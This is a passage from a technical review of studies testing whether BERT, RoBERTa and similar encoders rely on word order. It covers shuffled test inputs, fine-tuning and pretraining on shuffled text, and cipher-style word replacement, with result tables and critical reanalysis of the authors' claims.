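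The models are not pure bag-of-words models either. Such a model would give every shuffle the same label as the original, so $P^c$ would be 1 and $P^f$ would be 0. RoBERTa-large changed its answer on 29% of the shuffles of pairs it had got right, so word order has some effect on its output. The $P^f$ of 0.383 is only weak evidence that shuffling sometimes repairs mistakes, because the average leaves out the pairs with no accepted shuffle, and including them could lower it to 0.33, the guessing rate.

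The figures also imply each model's approximate accuracy on a single random shuffle. For RoBERTa-large this is 0.906 × 0.707 from the pairs it originally got right, plus at least 0.081 × 0.383 from the others, or about 0.67. The same calculation gives about 0.68 for DistilBERT and between 0.64 and 0.68 for InferSent. Shuffling lowers RoBERTa-large's accuracy by about 23 points and InferSent's by almost nothing, so RoBERTa-large's 25-point lead over InferSent nearly disappears. Most of that lead on MNLI therefore seems to depend on normal word order, although some of the loss may occur simply because shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model.

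The results in Chinese were similar. On OCNLI, a Chinese inference dataset, RoBERTa-large had an accuracy of 0.784 on normal text and a $P^c$ of 0.726.

### Do the models rebuild the sentence?

Sinha and colleagues looked for properties that make a shuffle more acceptable, and found that acceptance rose with the number of neighbouring word pairs it preserved. But the transformers still accepted about 66% of the shuffles that preserved the fewest pairs, so preserved pairs cannot fully explain why the models accept shuffled sentences.

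They then tested a more abstract idea, that a word carries information about the parts of speech that usually surround it. They labelled every word in the training data with one of 17 parts of speech and recorded which ones tend to occur within a short distance of each word. "River", for example, might usually have determiners, prepositions, nouns and punctuation marks nearby. If three of these four are also among the most common around "river" in a test sentence, the word scores 0.75. They averaged the word scores to get a sentence score, then divided the shuffled sentence's score by the original's to measure how well the shuffle preserved typical neighbourhoods.

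Acceptance increased with this ratio for the three transformers, but stayed flat or fell for the recurrent and convolutional models. This fits the idea that transformers partly reconstruct a sentence from what they know about each word's usual neighbours. However, it is only a correlation, and shuffles with typical neighbourhoods may also preserve more of the original phrases. Sinha and colleagues call for further verification.

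### How well people do

To compare the models with people, Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled MNLI pairs to two experts in language inference, one of them a linguist. One expert labelled 58.1% of the pairs correctly and the other 37.8%, while random guessing would get 33%. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people do much worse than RoBERTa on shuffled pairs.

The comparison is unfair to the experts because it used only shuffles that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly, so the model's score was 100% by construction. Half of the 200 shuffles came from pairs that the model had got right in normal order and half from pairs that it had got wrong. On an equal mix of unselected shuffles, its $P^c$ and $P^f$ imply a score between 52% and 55%, below that of the better expert. This doesn't show that people do better, because the selected shuffles may have been easier for people too. The two experts'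 scores also differ by 20 points, which makes them a weak basis for any claim about human ability.

Gupta and colleagues also showed crowd workers 900 damaged sentences and 900 normal ones, and asked them to mark a sentence as invalid if it was unnatural and incomprehensible. By majority vote of three workers, 94.2% of the shuffled sentences were invalid, against 7.8% of the normal ones. In another test, workers reconstructed damaged inference pairs as best they could and then labelled them. They got 35% right, compared with 77% for normal pairs.

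The 35% figure covers 50 examples of each of nine kinds of damage, some of which delete or replace words, so it is weak evidence of how well people handle shuffling alone.

### Nine ways to destroy a sentence

Gupta and colleagues call the nine kinds of damage destructive transformations, meaning changes after which no label should apply. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on normal text, then transformed one sentence of each test pair. Four of the transformations rearrange words. Another four use gradients, which estimate how much each token matters to the model's output, to find either the less important half of the tokens or the single most important one. In the last, a small translation program trained on examples of one label writes a new sentence.

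The table shows how often the prediction stayed the same. For the two transformations that copy text from one sentence to the other, it shows how often the model answered "entailment" or "paraphrase".

| Transformation | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | Judged invalid by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the words alphabetically | 79.1 | 88.3 | 83.3 | 94.1 |
| Reverse the words | 76.9 | 86.8 | 82.5 | 95.6 |
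| Shuffle, keeping no neighbouring pair | 79.4 | 88.4 | 84.8 | 94.2 |
| Copy the other sentence and sort it | 90.5 | 93.5 | – | 95.4 |
| Replace the less important half with random words | 63.0 | 69.9 | 78.1 | 91.2 |
| Replace the less important half with repeated important words | 49.7 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 100 |
| Delete the less important half | 69.4 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Copy only the other sentence's most important word | 80.4 | 98.9 | – | 100 |
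| Generate text typical of one label | 57.0 | 72.5 | 75.2 | 79.9 |

Gupta and colleagues compare these numbers with random guessing. That baseline is a little low for QQP because its labels are uneven, but the 88.4% after shuffling is also far above what a model would get by always choosing the more common label.

The MNLI shuffling result also fits the earlier one. RoBERTa-large kept 81.9% of its predictions when only the hypothesis was shuffled, compared with 70.7% ($P^c$) when both sentences were. The intact premise probably helped, as the intact sentence may have done in Pham and colleagues' pair tasks. Larger models were not more sensitive to order, as BERT-base kept 76.9% of its predictions after shuffling and BERT-large kept 78.2%.

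The models were also very confident. Across the transformations, RoBERTa-base gave its chosen label an average probability of 94.6% on MNLI, compared with 98.3% on normal text. On QQP, the average barely changed.

Calibration, which adjusts a model so that its confidence matches its accuracy, did little to fix this. Gupta and colleagues tried three standard methods. All of them improved calibration on normal MNLI text, but the share of predictions that stayed the same after the word-rearranging transformations remained between 80% and 82%. Temperature scaling, one of the three, could not have changed this share, because it divides all the model's scores by the same number, which changes the confidence but never the top label. A fairer test is whether calibrated confidence separates damaged text from normal text, and it did so poorly. Rejecting every input below a confidence threshold caught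 58% of the damaged examples in MNLI and 29% in QQP.

### Should a model reject a shuffled sentence?

Both teams assume that a shuffled sentence has no correct label. Sinha and colleagues argue from truth-conditional semantics, the theory that understanding a sentence means knowing what the world would be like if it were true. On this view, a shuffled sentence has no truth conditions, so it cannot entail anything or follow from anything. They therefore expect a good model to answer "neutral" every time or to spread its answers evenly over the three labels. Gupta and colleagues rule out "neutral" as well, because they consider a shuffled hypothesis to be no sentence at all, rather than an unrelated one.

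A classifier with three labels cannot express any of this. It sees no scrambled text in training and has no "invalid" label, so the task does not define how it should handle such input. Guessing the intended meaning is one reasonable policy, and *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) supports it with evidence that the original order can usually be recovered from the words.

Kulmizev and Nivre (2021), in *Schrödinger's Tree*, argue that a model's insensitivity to word order does not show that it lacks syntax. Languages also signal sentence structure with function words, agreement and case endings. An English speaker can work out who is chasing whom in "chases the cats the dog", because the singular verb fits only the dog. Kulmizev and Nivre add that the conclusion depends on whether one blames the model or the task. Pham and colleagues found much the same behaviour as Sinha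 and colleagues but mostly blamed the GLUE benchmark. For inference datasets, Kulmizev and Nivre think the task deserves much of the blame, because crowd workers left cues, such as overlapping words and words typical of one label, that make syntax unnecessary.

The case for guessing often includes evidence from human reading. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, found that the brain's language areas respond as strongly to sentences with a few local word swaps as to normal ones. Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, suggest instead that readers repair such sentences and then parse them as usual. Their participants saw a sentence one word at a time and could drag the words into a better order. They could largely repair local swaps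 but had much more trouble with reversed sentences. Reversed sentences also produced a weak response in the language areas, even though neighbouring words stayed next to each other.

The shuffles in the inference studies are much closer to the severe scrambling than to the local swaps, so human tolerance of reordered words is a poor defence of the models, at least by the standard of ordinary reading. Someone with unlimited time and a premise to compare against may do better, as one of the two experts did.

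Whichever side is right, the confidence is hard to defend. RoBERTa-base changed its answer on about a fifth of the shuffled MNLI hypotheses, yet it gave its answers an average probability of 95%, which is higher than a sensible guess would warrant. High confidence is even harder to defend for the copied single words, because they leave no sentence to reconstruct. In one QQP example, the model gave a 99.98% probability that the fragment "ora" was a paraphrase of a question about posting on Quora.

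Recent work finds a similar tolerance of scrambled text, and a similar insensitivity to word order, in large language models. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answer to a contest mathematics problem from a chain of reasoning with its words shuffled. They scored 62% to 90%, but at most 2.7% when random words replaced the original ones. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) finds that models often explain a scrambled fixed expression correctly but fail to restore its exact order. This tolerance can help a system cope with damaged text, but it becomes a problem when the order carries the meaning.

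### Training models to reject shuffled text

Sinha and colleagues tried to train RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the labels when text is shuffled. They added one shuffled copy of each MNLI training pair and rewarded high entropy in the model's predictions on that copy. $\Omega_{\max}$ on MNLI fell from 0.984 to 0.328, while accuracy on unshuffled pairs rose from 0.905 to 0.908. Accuracy on the two harder parts of ANLI fell slightly.

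The drop to 0.328 is what one would expect if the model gave every shuffled pair the same label, which would be right for about a third of them. If it were undecided and varied its answers, it would score close to 1, like the random guesser. The scores on all seven test sets lie between 0.328 and 0.334, so the model probably did use a single label. It seems to have learned to recognise shuffled text and give it a default label.

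Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label and trained the model on all nine kinds of damaged text. The model then detected 97.1% of the damaged examples in MNLI and 95.2% of those in QQP. Accuracy on normal MNLI text fell from 87.3% to 85.4%, although they describe the result as robustness without a drop in performance. Entropy training combined with a confidence threshold reduced MNLI accuracy less, to 86.1%, but detected fewer damaged examples (89.2%).

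The detectors also worked best on corruption similar to what they were trained on. A model trained only on shuffled sentences detected over 98% of sorted, reversed and shuffled sentences, but only 33% of sentences with half the words deleted.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, used the same idea, shuffling single words, word pairs and word triples. Their BERT model classified 94% to 99.5% of shuffled MNLI sentence pairs as invalid, and only about 1.3% of normal ones. It also classified at least 93% of shuffled sentence pairs from ANLI as invalid, although ANLI was not in its training data.

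HANS is the more important test because it checks whether a model uses word order to understand normal text, not just to recognise scrambled text. In its grammatical sentence pairs, the hypothesis reuses the premise's words but often doesn't follow from it. When the hypothesis was a continuous stretch of the premise that did not follow from it, ordinary BERT answered correctly 0.6% of the time and the new model 38.1%. When the hypothesis was a complete grammatical unit of the premise, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. Training a model to reject shuffled text seems to make it somewhat more sensitive to structure in normal sentences, but both of the new model's scores are below the 50% that random guessing would give.

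## Fine-tuning on shuffled sentences or replaced words

Shuffling only the test sentences measures how sensitive a fine-tuned classifier is to word order. Shuffling the fine-tuning sentences too, as Rau and Kamps (2022) did in *The Role of Complex NLP in Transformers for Text Ranking?*, lets the model learn to work without word order. If it still scores badly, the words alone were probably not enough for the task.

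All the encoders in these experiments were pretrained on normal text, so their weights may still contain information about word order that the fine-tuning examples lack.

### Shuffled training sentences, normal test sentences

Gupta and colleagues found that RoBERTa-base gave mostly the same answers on damaged test sentences. They also fine-tuned the model only on shuffled examples, in which no two neighbouring words stayed together, and tested it on the ordinary validation sets.

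| Task | Accuracy after normal fine-tuning | Accuracy after shuffled fine-tuning | Increase in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 87.31 | 84.56 | 22% |
| SNLI | 90.70 | 89.44 | 14% |
| QQP | 94.04 | 92.15 | 32% |
| MRPC | 89.46 | 84.80 | 44% |
| SST-2 | 94.04 | 91.97 | 35% |

On MNLI, the model reached 97% of its normal accuracy without training on a single intact example. Gupta and colleagues conclude that their models "do not use the right kind of evidence". The experiment shows that RoBERTa can learn most of these labels without using word order in the examples. But it does not show that a normally trained classifier relies on the same evidence, and in film reviews the words alone are often enough to determine the label. Word order also seems to help, since losing it increases the number of errors by between a seventh and nearly a half (last column).

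The normal test sentences make the result harder to interpret, because the encoder could still draw on the order in them.

### Shuffled sentences in training and test

Hessel and Schofield (2021), in *How effective is BERT without word ordering?*, closed this gap by shuffling the test sentences too. They lowercased each text, removed the punctuation and shuffled the words. Each training sentence got a new random order in every epoch, to stop the model from memorising one arrangement, while each test sentence got a single fixed order. They called these models BoW-BERT and BoW-RoBERTa, after "bag of words". Unlike a true bag-of-words model, however, these networks still have position embeddings, so they could give different outputs for different shuffles of the same words.

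The table gives their GLUE test results as accuracy, except for STS-B (Pearson correlation) and CoLA (Matthews correlation), both multiplied by 100. The last column is a true bag-of-words baseline built on GloVe, which are older word vectors that do not depend on context.

| Task | BERT, normal | BERT, shuffled | RoBERTa, normal | RoBERTa, shuffled | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 89.1 | 87.5 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 79.1 |
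| MNLI | 84.2 | 79.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 | 56.0 |
| QNLI | 90.6 | 86.2 | 92.9 | 86.8 | 72.1 |
| STS-B | 87.3 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 85.0 | 61.2 |
| SST-2 | 92.6 | 86.7 | 95.8 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| MRPC | 82.8 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| RTE | 68.4 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| CoLA | 50.7 | 14.3 | 58.8 | 10.4 | 0.0 |

BERT fine-tuned on shuffled text still beats the GloVe baseline on every task, and by 24 points on MNLI. Most of what pretraining adds on MNLI therefore remains even when the input has no word order.

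Hessel and Schofield's statement that no task except CoLA lost more than ten points is true of BERT but not of RoBERTa, which lost 10.3 points on SST-2 and 11.1 on RTE. RoBERTa lost more than BERT on six of the eight tasks, and on SST-2 it went from three points ahead of BERT to slightly behind. Part of this may be because the shuffled text had no capital letters, which RoBERTa's vocabulary distinguishes. Still, it fits the earlier finding that RoBERTa-large loses most of its lead over an older recurrent network when the words in the MNLI test pairs are shuffled. Better encoders seem to owe more of their advantage to word order.

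SST-2 is the cleanest task for comparing ways of shuffling, because it has no second sentence that might stay intact. Models trained and tested on normal reviews get 93% to 96%. Shuffling only the test reviews lowers this to around 80%. Shuffling both gives about 86%, so training on shuffled text recovers some of the loss. Gupta and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on shuffled reviews and tested on normal ones, got 92%. These figures come from different studies with different test sets, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But a model that is trained only on shuffled sentences and still scores six points higher on normal test sentences than on shuffled ones is probably using what it learned about word order in pretraining.

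GLUE also includes a hand-built diagnostic set of inference examples, grouped by the linguistic knowledge they require. After fine-tuning on shuffled sentences, BERT's score on double negation (as in "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying") fell from 31.7 to −4.3, where 0 means uninformed guessing. Its score on quantifiers such as "all" and "some" fell from 61.8 to 46.1. Its score on predicate-argument structure, which covers who did what to whom, barely changed, from 39.2 to 39.1, even though word order should matter most for this category in English. The most likely explanation is that BERT did not use word order for those examples even when fine-tuned on normal sentences, which is consistent with its low score of 39.

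Hessel and Schofield also compared the vectors of normal and shuffled sentences inside the pretrained networks, before any fine-tuning. They paired each word of the shuffled sentence with the most similar vector in the normal one and counted how often the two were the same word. This happened far more often than chance in every layer, though less often in the upper layers. But a network could pass this test perfectly by carrying each word's identity upwards, whatever else it recorded about order. Their second measure, the difference between the attention weights for the two versions, bears more directly on order. This difference also grew towards the upper layers, and individual attention heads varied widely.

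One practical reason to study shuffled fine-tuning is that libraries and hospitals can release some texts only as word counts. Copyright law, for instance, limits what HathiTrust, a digital library of 16 million volumes, can show of its protected books. Shuffled fine-tuning lowered BERT's score by about one point in predicting which Reddit posts cause controversy (65.2 to 64.1) and by less than one in detecting offensive posts. In sorting medical transcripts into 40 categories, shuffling raised BERT's accuracy from 30.1% to 34.3%. Shuffling probably helped because the transcripts average 578 words and BERT can read at most 512 tokens, so a shuffled transcript gives the model a sample of the whole document instead of its beginning. Simple averages of older word vectors did better still, at up to 39.4%.

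### Ranking search results without word order

Search engines have long used bag-of-words methods. The standard formula, BM25, scores a passage by how often the query's words occur in it, giving rare words more weight. A BERT ranker takes the query and passage together as input and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. Rau and Kamps fine-tuned such a ranker on MS MARCO, a large set of web questions and passages. On the 2020 test queries, BM25 scored 47.96 and BERT 68.95 on a measure that is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

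They then reordered the words within each query and each passage, either at random or by sorting them by their number in BERT's vocabulary. Sorting always gives the same sequence for the same words, so the input contains only word counts. In another version they removed the position embeddings, which makes BERT a bag-of-words model by construction. They also applied each ranker, without further training, to 250 queries on Robust04, a collection of news articles.

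| Fine-tuning text | Test text | MS MARCO | Robust04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 68.95 | 44.27 |
| Normal | Shuffled | 51.78 | 36.66 |
| Shuffled | Shuffled | 66.71 | 43.65 |
| Shuffled | Normal | 65.33 | 45.61 |
| Normal | Sorted | 52.36 | 39.49 |
| Sorted | Sorted | 67.05 | 42.48 |
| No position embeddings | No position embeddings | 66.34 | 46.22 |

These results show most clearly how corrupting the test data differs from corrupting the training data. Shuffling only the test text lowered the score by 17 points, nearly all of BERT's advantage over BM25. After fine-tuning on shuffled text, the loss was about two points. BERT can therefore rank almost as well without word order, although the test-only result alone would suggest that the ranker depends heavily on word order. The version without position embeddings lost 2.6 points on MS MARCO, a difference that was not statistically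 significant, and gained two on Robust04, whose queries are often just a few keywords.

Rau and Kamps also measured how similar the opening marker's final vector is between normal and reordered versions of the same text, on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.44 for pretrained BERT, 0.54 for the ranker fine-tuned on normal text, and 0.97 for the one fine-tuned on reordered text. Fine-tuning on normal text therefore made the output slightly less sensitive to order, because nothing in the task rewarded that sensitivity. The normal ranker was still quite sensitive to order, which explains why its performance collapsed on shuffled passages.

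Rau and Kamps repeated the experiment on GLUE without CoLA and reported average scores of 78.2 for normal text, 78.1 for sorted text and 75.4 for BERT without positions. They inferred that syntax does not seem to play a crucial role in solving GLUE. But the averages for normal and sorted text are close because large gains on some tasks offset losses on others. Sorting raised the score by 12.7 points on WNLI, a tiny set of pronoun puzzles with known defects, and by 5 points on RTE, where their normal model scored only 55.2, hardly better than always answering "entailment". It lowered the score on three of the larger tasks, by 4.6 points on MNLI, 4.1 on QNLI and 6.0 on SST-2.

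These losses agree closely with those of Hessel and Schofield. On MNLI, BERT lost 4.4 points with random shuffling, 4.6 with sorting and 4.5 without position embeddings. On SST-2 the losses were 5.9, 6.0 and 5.6. BERT without position embeddings has no information about word order, and the models trained on shuffled text did about as well, so their position embeddings apparently gave them nothing useful. Four to six points is therefore a fair estimate of how much BERT-base gains from word order on these tasks, once it has had a chance to adapt. On QQP, which mostly requires matching words, the loss is less than two points.

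Reading comprehension seems to depend more on word order. Hessel and Schofield cite an earlier result on DREAM, a multiple-choice test about dialogues, where BERT's accuracy fell from 63% to 41% when the words of both the passages and the questions were shuffled. Random guessing gives 33%.

### Shuffling in masked-word training

In *Linking artificial and human neural representations of language*, Gauthier and Levy (2019) fine-tuned pretrained BERT without labels, using 250 more steps of masked language modelling on book passages whose words they had shuffled within each sentence or across a whole paragraph. They then tested how well brain scans of eight people reading 384 simple sentences predicted the model's vector for each sentence. The version fine-tuned on shuffled paragraphs matched the scans better than ordinary BERT did, whereas fine-tuning on standard tasks such as MNLI and SST-2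 made the match worse.

Gauthier and Levy's probes indicate that this version had lost syntactic detail. A few hundred training steps on scrambled text can thus weaken an encoder's representation of sentence structure, at least when it is trained to predict words. Gauthier and Levy leave open whether the better match reflects a property of the brain or only of brain scans, which may be too coarse to pick up syntax. Wu and colleagues list this paper among those that found BERT-like models largely insensitive to word order, but it did not measure any classifier's accuracy on shuffled text.

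### Replacing every word

Word replacement, unlike shuffling, keeps the order of a sentence and changes its words. In *Identifying the Limits of Cross-Domain Knowledge Transfer for Pretrained Models*, Wu and colleagues replaced every word in a dataset with another word from the same dataset, in both the training and test examples, and then fine-tuned BERT-base on the result.

The word replacement has two versions. In the frequency-matched version, each word is replaced by one that is about as common and that BERT's tokenizer splits into the same number of pieces. In the random version, any word can replace any other. The film-review phrase "the worst titles in recent cinematic history" becomes "a engaging semi is everyone dull dark" in the frequency-matched version and "kitsch theatrically tranquil andys loaf shorty lauper" in the random version.

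Each word is replaced with the same substitute wherever it appears. If "woodwind instruments" becomes "confessor witnesses" in a QNLI question, it does so in the answer sentence too. The replacement is in effect a cipher, which preserves all the relations between the words in the dataset.

Wu and colleagues used four classification tasks: QNLI, MRPC, SNLI (the older inference dataset, with 550,000 training pairs) and SST-3 (a version of the film-review task with a third, neutral label). They also used two tasks in which the model classifies every word of a sentence. These were part-of-speech tagging on English web text and named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) on news text. Their main comparison was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, which started from GloVe vectors. The scores are averages over three runs, given as F1 for SST-3 and entity recognition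 and as accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | BERT, normal | BERT, matched frequency | BERT, random words | LSTM, normal | LSTM, matched frequency | Bag of words, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-3 | .71 | .65 | .64 | .62 | .57 | .59 |
| SNLI | .91 | .84 | .82 | .78 | .72 | .66 |
| QNLI | .91 | .82 | .79 | .68 | .62 | .62 |
| MRPC | .86 | .82 | .78 | .72 | .69 | .70 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | .97 | .86 | .81 | .85 | .80 | .65 |
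| Entity recognition | .95 | .74 | .72 | .75 | .61 | .28 |

On all four classification tasks, BERT did better on coded text than the LSTM did on normal English. On SNLI, BERT scored .84 or .82, against .78 for the LSTM. This comparison does not prove that BERT's pretraining helped, because the LSTM is a weak baseline, with about a million weights against BERT's 110 million. BERT might have learned the code from scratch simply because it is a bigger network.

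### What carries over when the words are wrong

Wu and colleagues ran several controls. One tested whether the code tended to replace words with similar ones, such as "good" with "great", which would preserve a review's sentiment and explain the result. They trained a bag-of-words classifier on normal text and applied it to the coded text without further training. Its accuracy dropped sharply, so the replacements did not keep the link between words and labels.

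Wu and colleagues also trained BERT models of different depths on the coded data from random weights, to separate the effect of pretraining from that of model size. They compared each with a pretrained BERT cut down to the same number of layers. On the classification tasks, the pretrained models were better at every depth, and the gap widened as layers were added. The comparison was slightly unequal because they tried seven learning rates for pretrained BERT but only one for the randomly initialised models, although they trained some of these for 500 passes through the data, and for 5,000 on the small MRPC set. The LSTM, by contrast, did equally well on coded text with GloVe vectors and with random ones, so it was probably learning the vocabulary from scratch.

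Pretraining alone was not enough either. When Wu and colleagues froze BERT and trained only the classification layer on top, scores on three of the tasks fell substantially. BERT's pretrained vectors for the coded sentences were of limited use until fine-tuning adjusted the layers.

Fine-tuning does not seem to teach BERT which original word each replacement stands for, for example by moving the vector for "confessor" towards the one for "woodwind". Wu and colleagues compared each word's vector with that of its replacement before and after fine-tuning and found almost no change in similarity, though they could check only the roughly 30% of BERT's vocabulary that also appears in the replacement lists. They also trained probes to recover the original word from the vectors in each layer, with a control task using random words to discount what the probes could learn by themselves. The probes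 recovered little. BERT also needed no more training steps on text with replaced words than on normal text, whereas it would probably have needed more if it had to relearn thousands of words first.

The transfer must therefore come from something that does not depend on what the words mean. Word matching is a good candidate in the pair tasks. Attention heads like the word-matching ones that Pham and colleagues found in RoBERTa can link "confessor" to "confessor" as easily as "woodwind" to "woodwind". BERT's largest lead over the other models on coded text is on QNLI, where overlap between question and answer is a strong cue. Word frequency contributes a little, since random replacement lowered scores on the classification tasks by one to four points more than frequency matching did. Wu and colleagues also suggest higher-order frequency patterns as a possible source, and admit that their experiments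 do not fully explain the result.

Relearning probably explains more of the result on SST-3, which has no second sentence. Many of its 159,000 training phrases are short and have their own labels, so a model can learn from them which codewords are favourable.

Wu and colleagues argue that their coded examples are meaningless, so success on such tasks may be poor evidence that a model understands language. This is only partly convincing. A consistent code makes the text meaningless to an English reader without the key, but it removes almost no information from the dataset, only clues inside words such as a shared ending. To a model that starts from random weights, coded English is hardly different from English, because its word vectors all start out arbitrary. A model that learned to solve coded NLI properly from 550,000 examples would have learned something real about the coded language.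 The stronger evidence against the benchmarks is that BERT scored .82 on QNLI while recovering little of the code.

### Why labelling single words fails

On coded text, BERT scored a respectable .86 for part-of-speech tagging and .74 for entity recognition, the latter still well above the simpler baselines. Randomly initialised BERT models did nearly as well as the pretrained ones, so pretraining contributed almost nothing to these scores.

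Wu and colleagues suggest that labelling depends more on word identity because the model must classify each token. This is plausible because each token's label comes from its own final vector, and residual connections carry its input vector up through every layer. If "Kuwait" replaces a verb, the strongest information in that vector is wrong. On normal text, the same information makes pretrained BERT good at tagging, since the probes of Tenney and colleagues could read most part-of-speech labels from the input vectors alone.

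Replacing words harms sentence classification less than tagging, because a classifier can rely on a few common codewords, or on the match between two sentences, and ignore the rest. A tagger has to label every word, including rare ones that may never occur in the training data. In real English, BERT has learned from pretraining that an unfamiliar surname in the news is used like other surnames. In coded English, the surname might be replaced by "stink", and neither pretraining nor 12,500 training sentences can help much, although the surrounding words still give some clue.

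Noisy replacement has a different effect. Arnold, Kemmerzell and Schreiner (*Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT*, 2023) pretrained BERT on text in which a privacy method had replaced many words with close neighbours. They found that the model still captured properties of single words but captured relations between stretches of text less well.

### Whether order or identity matters more

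In *Oolong*, Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou (2022) compared the loss of word order with the loss of word identity to find out what makes it hard to transfer a model to a new language. They changed one aspect of the GLUE tasks at a time and fine-tuned RoBERTa, DeBERTa (a later BERT variant) and the multilingual XLM-R on each version. Some versions rearranged the words to follow the order of French or Japanese phrases, while others reversed or shuffled them. To remove word identity, they either shuffled the rows of the model's table of word vectors, so that each token got another's vector, or filled the table with random numbers.

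The models adapted to French or Japanese word order with small losses in performance. Random order reduced performance significantly more, since there was no consistent pattern to learn. Any interference with the word vectors reduced it far more than either kind of reordering, and the ranking was the same after fine-tuning on three non-English inference datasets.

This seems to conflict with the robust transfer that Wu, Liu and Potts reported a year earlier, mostly because the two results use different standards of comparison. Random replacement lowered BERT's score by 12 points on QNLI and 9 on SNLI, leaving it good compared with an LSTM but poor compared with BERT on normal text. Shuffling lowered BERT's QNLI score by only about 4 points. The GLUE average also includes small datasets such as RTE, from which a model can relearn very little vocabulary.

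Wu, Tamkin and Papadimitriou then pretrained the models further, using masked language modelling on 15 million tokens of the transformed text, before fine-tuning. This reduced the losses from changed word order, but the models with shuffled or random word vectors did not recover. Fifteen million tokens is far less than one per cent of RoBERTa's original pretraining text, so those models might still recover with much longer training.

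## Pretraining on shuffled text

The encoders in the previous experiments all learned from normal text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis: Order Word Matters Pre-training for Little*, Sinha and colleagues instead pretrained RoBERTa-base on scrambled sentences, then fine-tuned it on normal ones. On the tasks scored by accuracy, it averaged only 3.3 points below a RoBERTa pretrained on normal text.

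### Shuffling a corpus

Sinha and colleagues pretrained their models on 16GB of books and Wikipedia, a tenth of the text used for the published RoBERTa, and for 100,000 steps instead of 500,000. These differences make the published model's scores the wrong comparison, so they pretrained their own RoBERTa on unshuffled text as a baseline. They trained three copies of each model from different random starting points, using 64 GPUs for up to three days per copy.

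The 1-gram shuffle moves every word in a sentence to a new position. The six-word sentence "the dog chased a small cat" allows 265 such shuffles, and the procedure picks one, such as "small chased cat the dog a". This version happens to keep "the dog" together, which is allowed because the rule only forbids a word from staying in its original position.

The 4-gram shuffle joins runs of four words into single units before shuffling. In "the dog chased a small cat", it might join "dog chased a small", leaving three units: "the", the joined phrase and "cat". Only two arrangements move all three, "dog chased a small cat the" and "cat the dog chased a small", and the first keeps five of the six words in their normal order. In longer sentences, the shuffle joins as many phrases as will fit. The 2-gram and 3-gram shuffles work the same way. Text shuffled by 4-grams therefore contains a lot of ordinary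 grammar, so the 1-gram model is the real test of learning without word order.

Sinha and colleagues used the same random seed for every sentence, so all sentences of the same length got the same rearrangement, which a model might learn to reverse. To check this, they pretrained another 1-gram model on text shuffled with varying seeds. It scored within half a point of the first on six GLUE tasks and higher on PAWS (91.99 against 89.69), so the repeated rearrangements do not seem to have helped the first model. The paper's text suggests that the seed changed with every sentence, but a table caption suggests that it changed only with each fifth of the corpus. In that case there would still be only about five rearrangements for each sentence length, and the check would be weaker.

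Four other models serve as controls:

- The no-position model learned from normal text but has no position embeddings, in pretraining or in fine-tuning.
- The frequency-only model learned from a corpus of the same size made by drawing words at random according to how common they are, so the text contains no information about which words occur together.
- The window-shuffled model learned from text whose words were shuffled across stretches of up to 512 tokens, not within single sentences.
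- The random-weights model had no pretraining at all.

### Scores after normal fine-tuning

Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned each model on unshuffled examples of seven GLUE tasks and of PAWS, a paraphrase dataset in which word order matters. The table shows mean accuracy, except for CoLA, where it shows the Matthews correlation multiplied by 100 and its standard deviation across runs.

| Pretraining | QNLI | RTE | QQP | SST-2 | MRPC | MNLI | PAWS | CoLA |
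|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 92.45 | 73.62 | 91.25 | 93.75 | 89.09 | 86.08 | 94.49 | 52.45 ± 21.2 |
| 4-grams shuffled | 91.65 | 70.94 | 91.39 | 92.46 | 86.90 | 83.79 | 94.26 | 35.25 ± 32.2 |
| 3-grams shuffled | 91.56 | 69.75 | 91.22 | 91.97 | 86.22 | 83.83 | 94.03 | 40.78 ± 23.0 |
| 2-grams shuffled | 90.51 | 70.00 | 91.33 | 91.78 | 85.90 | 83.45 | 93.53 | 50.83 ± 5.8 |
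| 1-grams shuffled | 89.05 | 68.48 | 91.01 | 90.41 | 86.06 | 82.64 | 89.69 | 31.08 ± 10.0 |
| Shuffled in 512-token windows | 84.97 | 56.09 | 90.15 | 86.11 | 79.41 | 77.58 | 77.30 | 12.54 ± 5.6 |
| No position embeddings | 77.59 | 54.78 | 87.78 | 83.21 | 72.78 | 63.35 | 57.22 | 2.37 ± 3.2 |
| Frequency only | 66.94 | 53.70 | 85.57 | 83.17 | 70.57 | 71.93 | 58.59 | 0.92 ± 2.1 |
| None (random weights) | 62.17 | 52.97 | 81.53 | 82.00 | 70.32 | 65.70 | 56.62 | 8.06 ± 1.6 |

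On the accuracy tasks, the 4-gram model is on average only 1.3 points below the normal model, and the 1-gram model is 3.3 points below. Whether 3.3 points is small depends on the comparison. Normal pretraining adds 12 points on SST-2 and 38 on PAWS over the random-weights model, and 1-gram pretraining achieves between 72% (SST-2) and 98% (QQP) of the gain from normal pretraining on each task. But the 1-gram model makes about 50% more errors than the normal model on SST-2, and nearly twice as many on PAWS.

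Sinha and colleagues also report a relative loss, which they define as the drop in score divided by the gap between the normal model's score and the score from guessing. Their printed figures instead match the drop divided by the normal model's score, which makes the losses look smaller. For the 1-gram model, they report losses of 5.1% on PAWS and 7.0% on RTE, while the stated formula gives about 11% and 22%.

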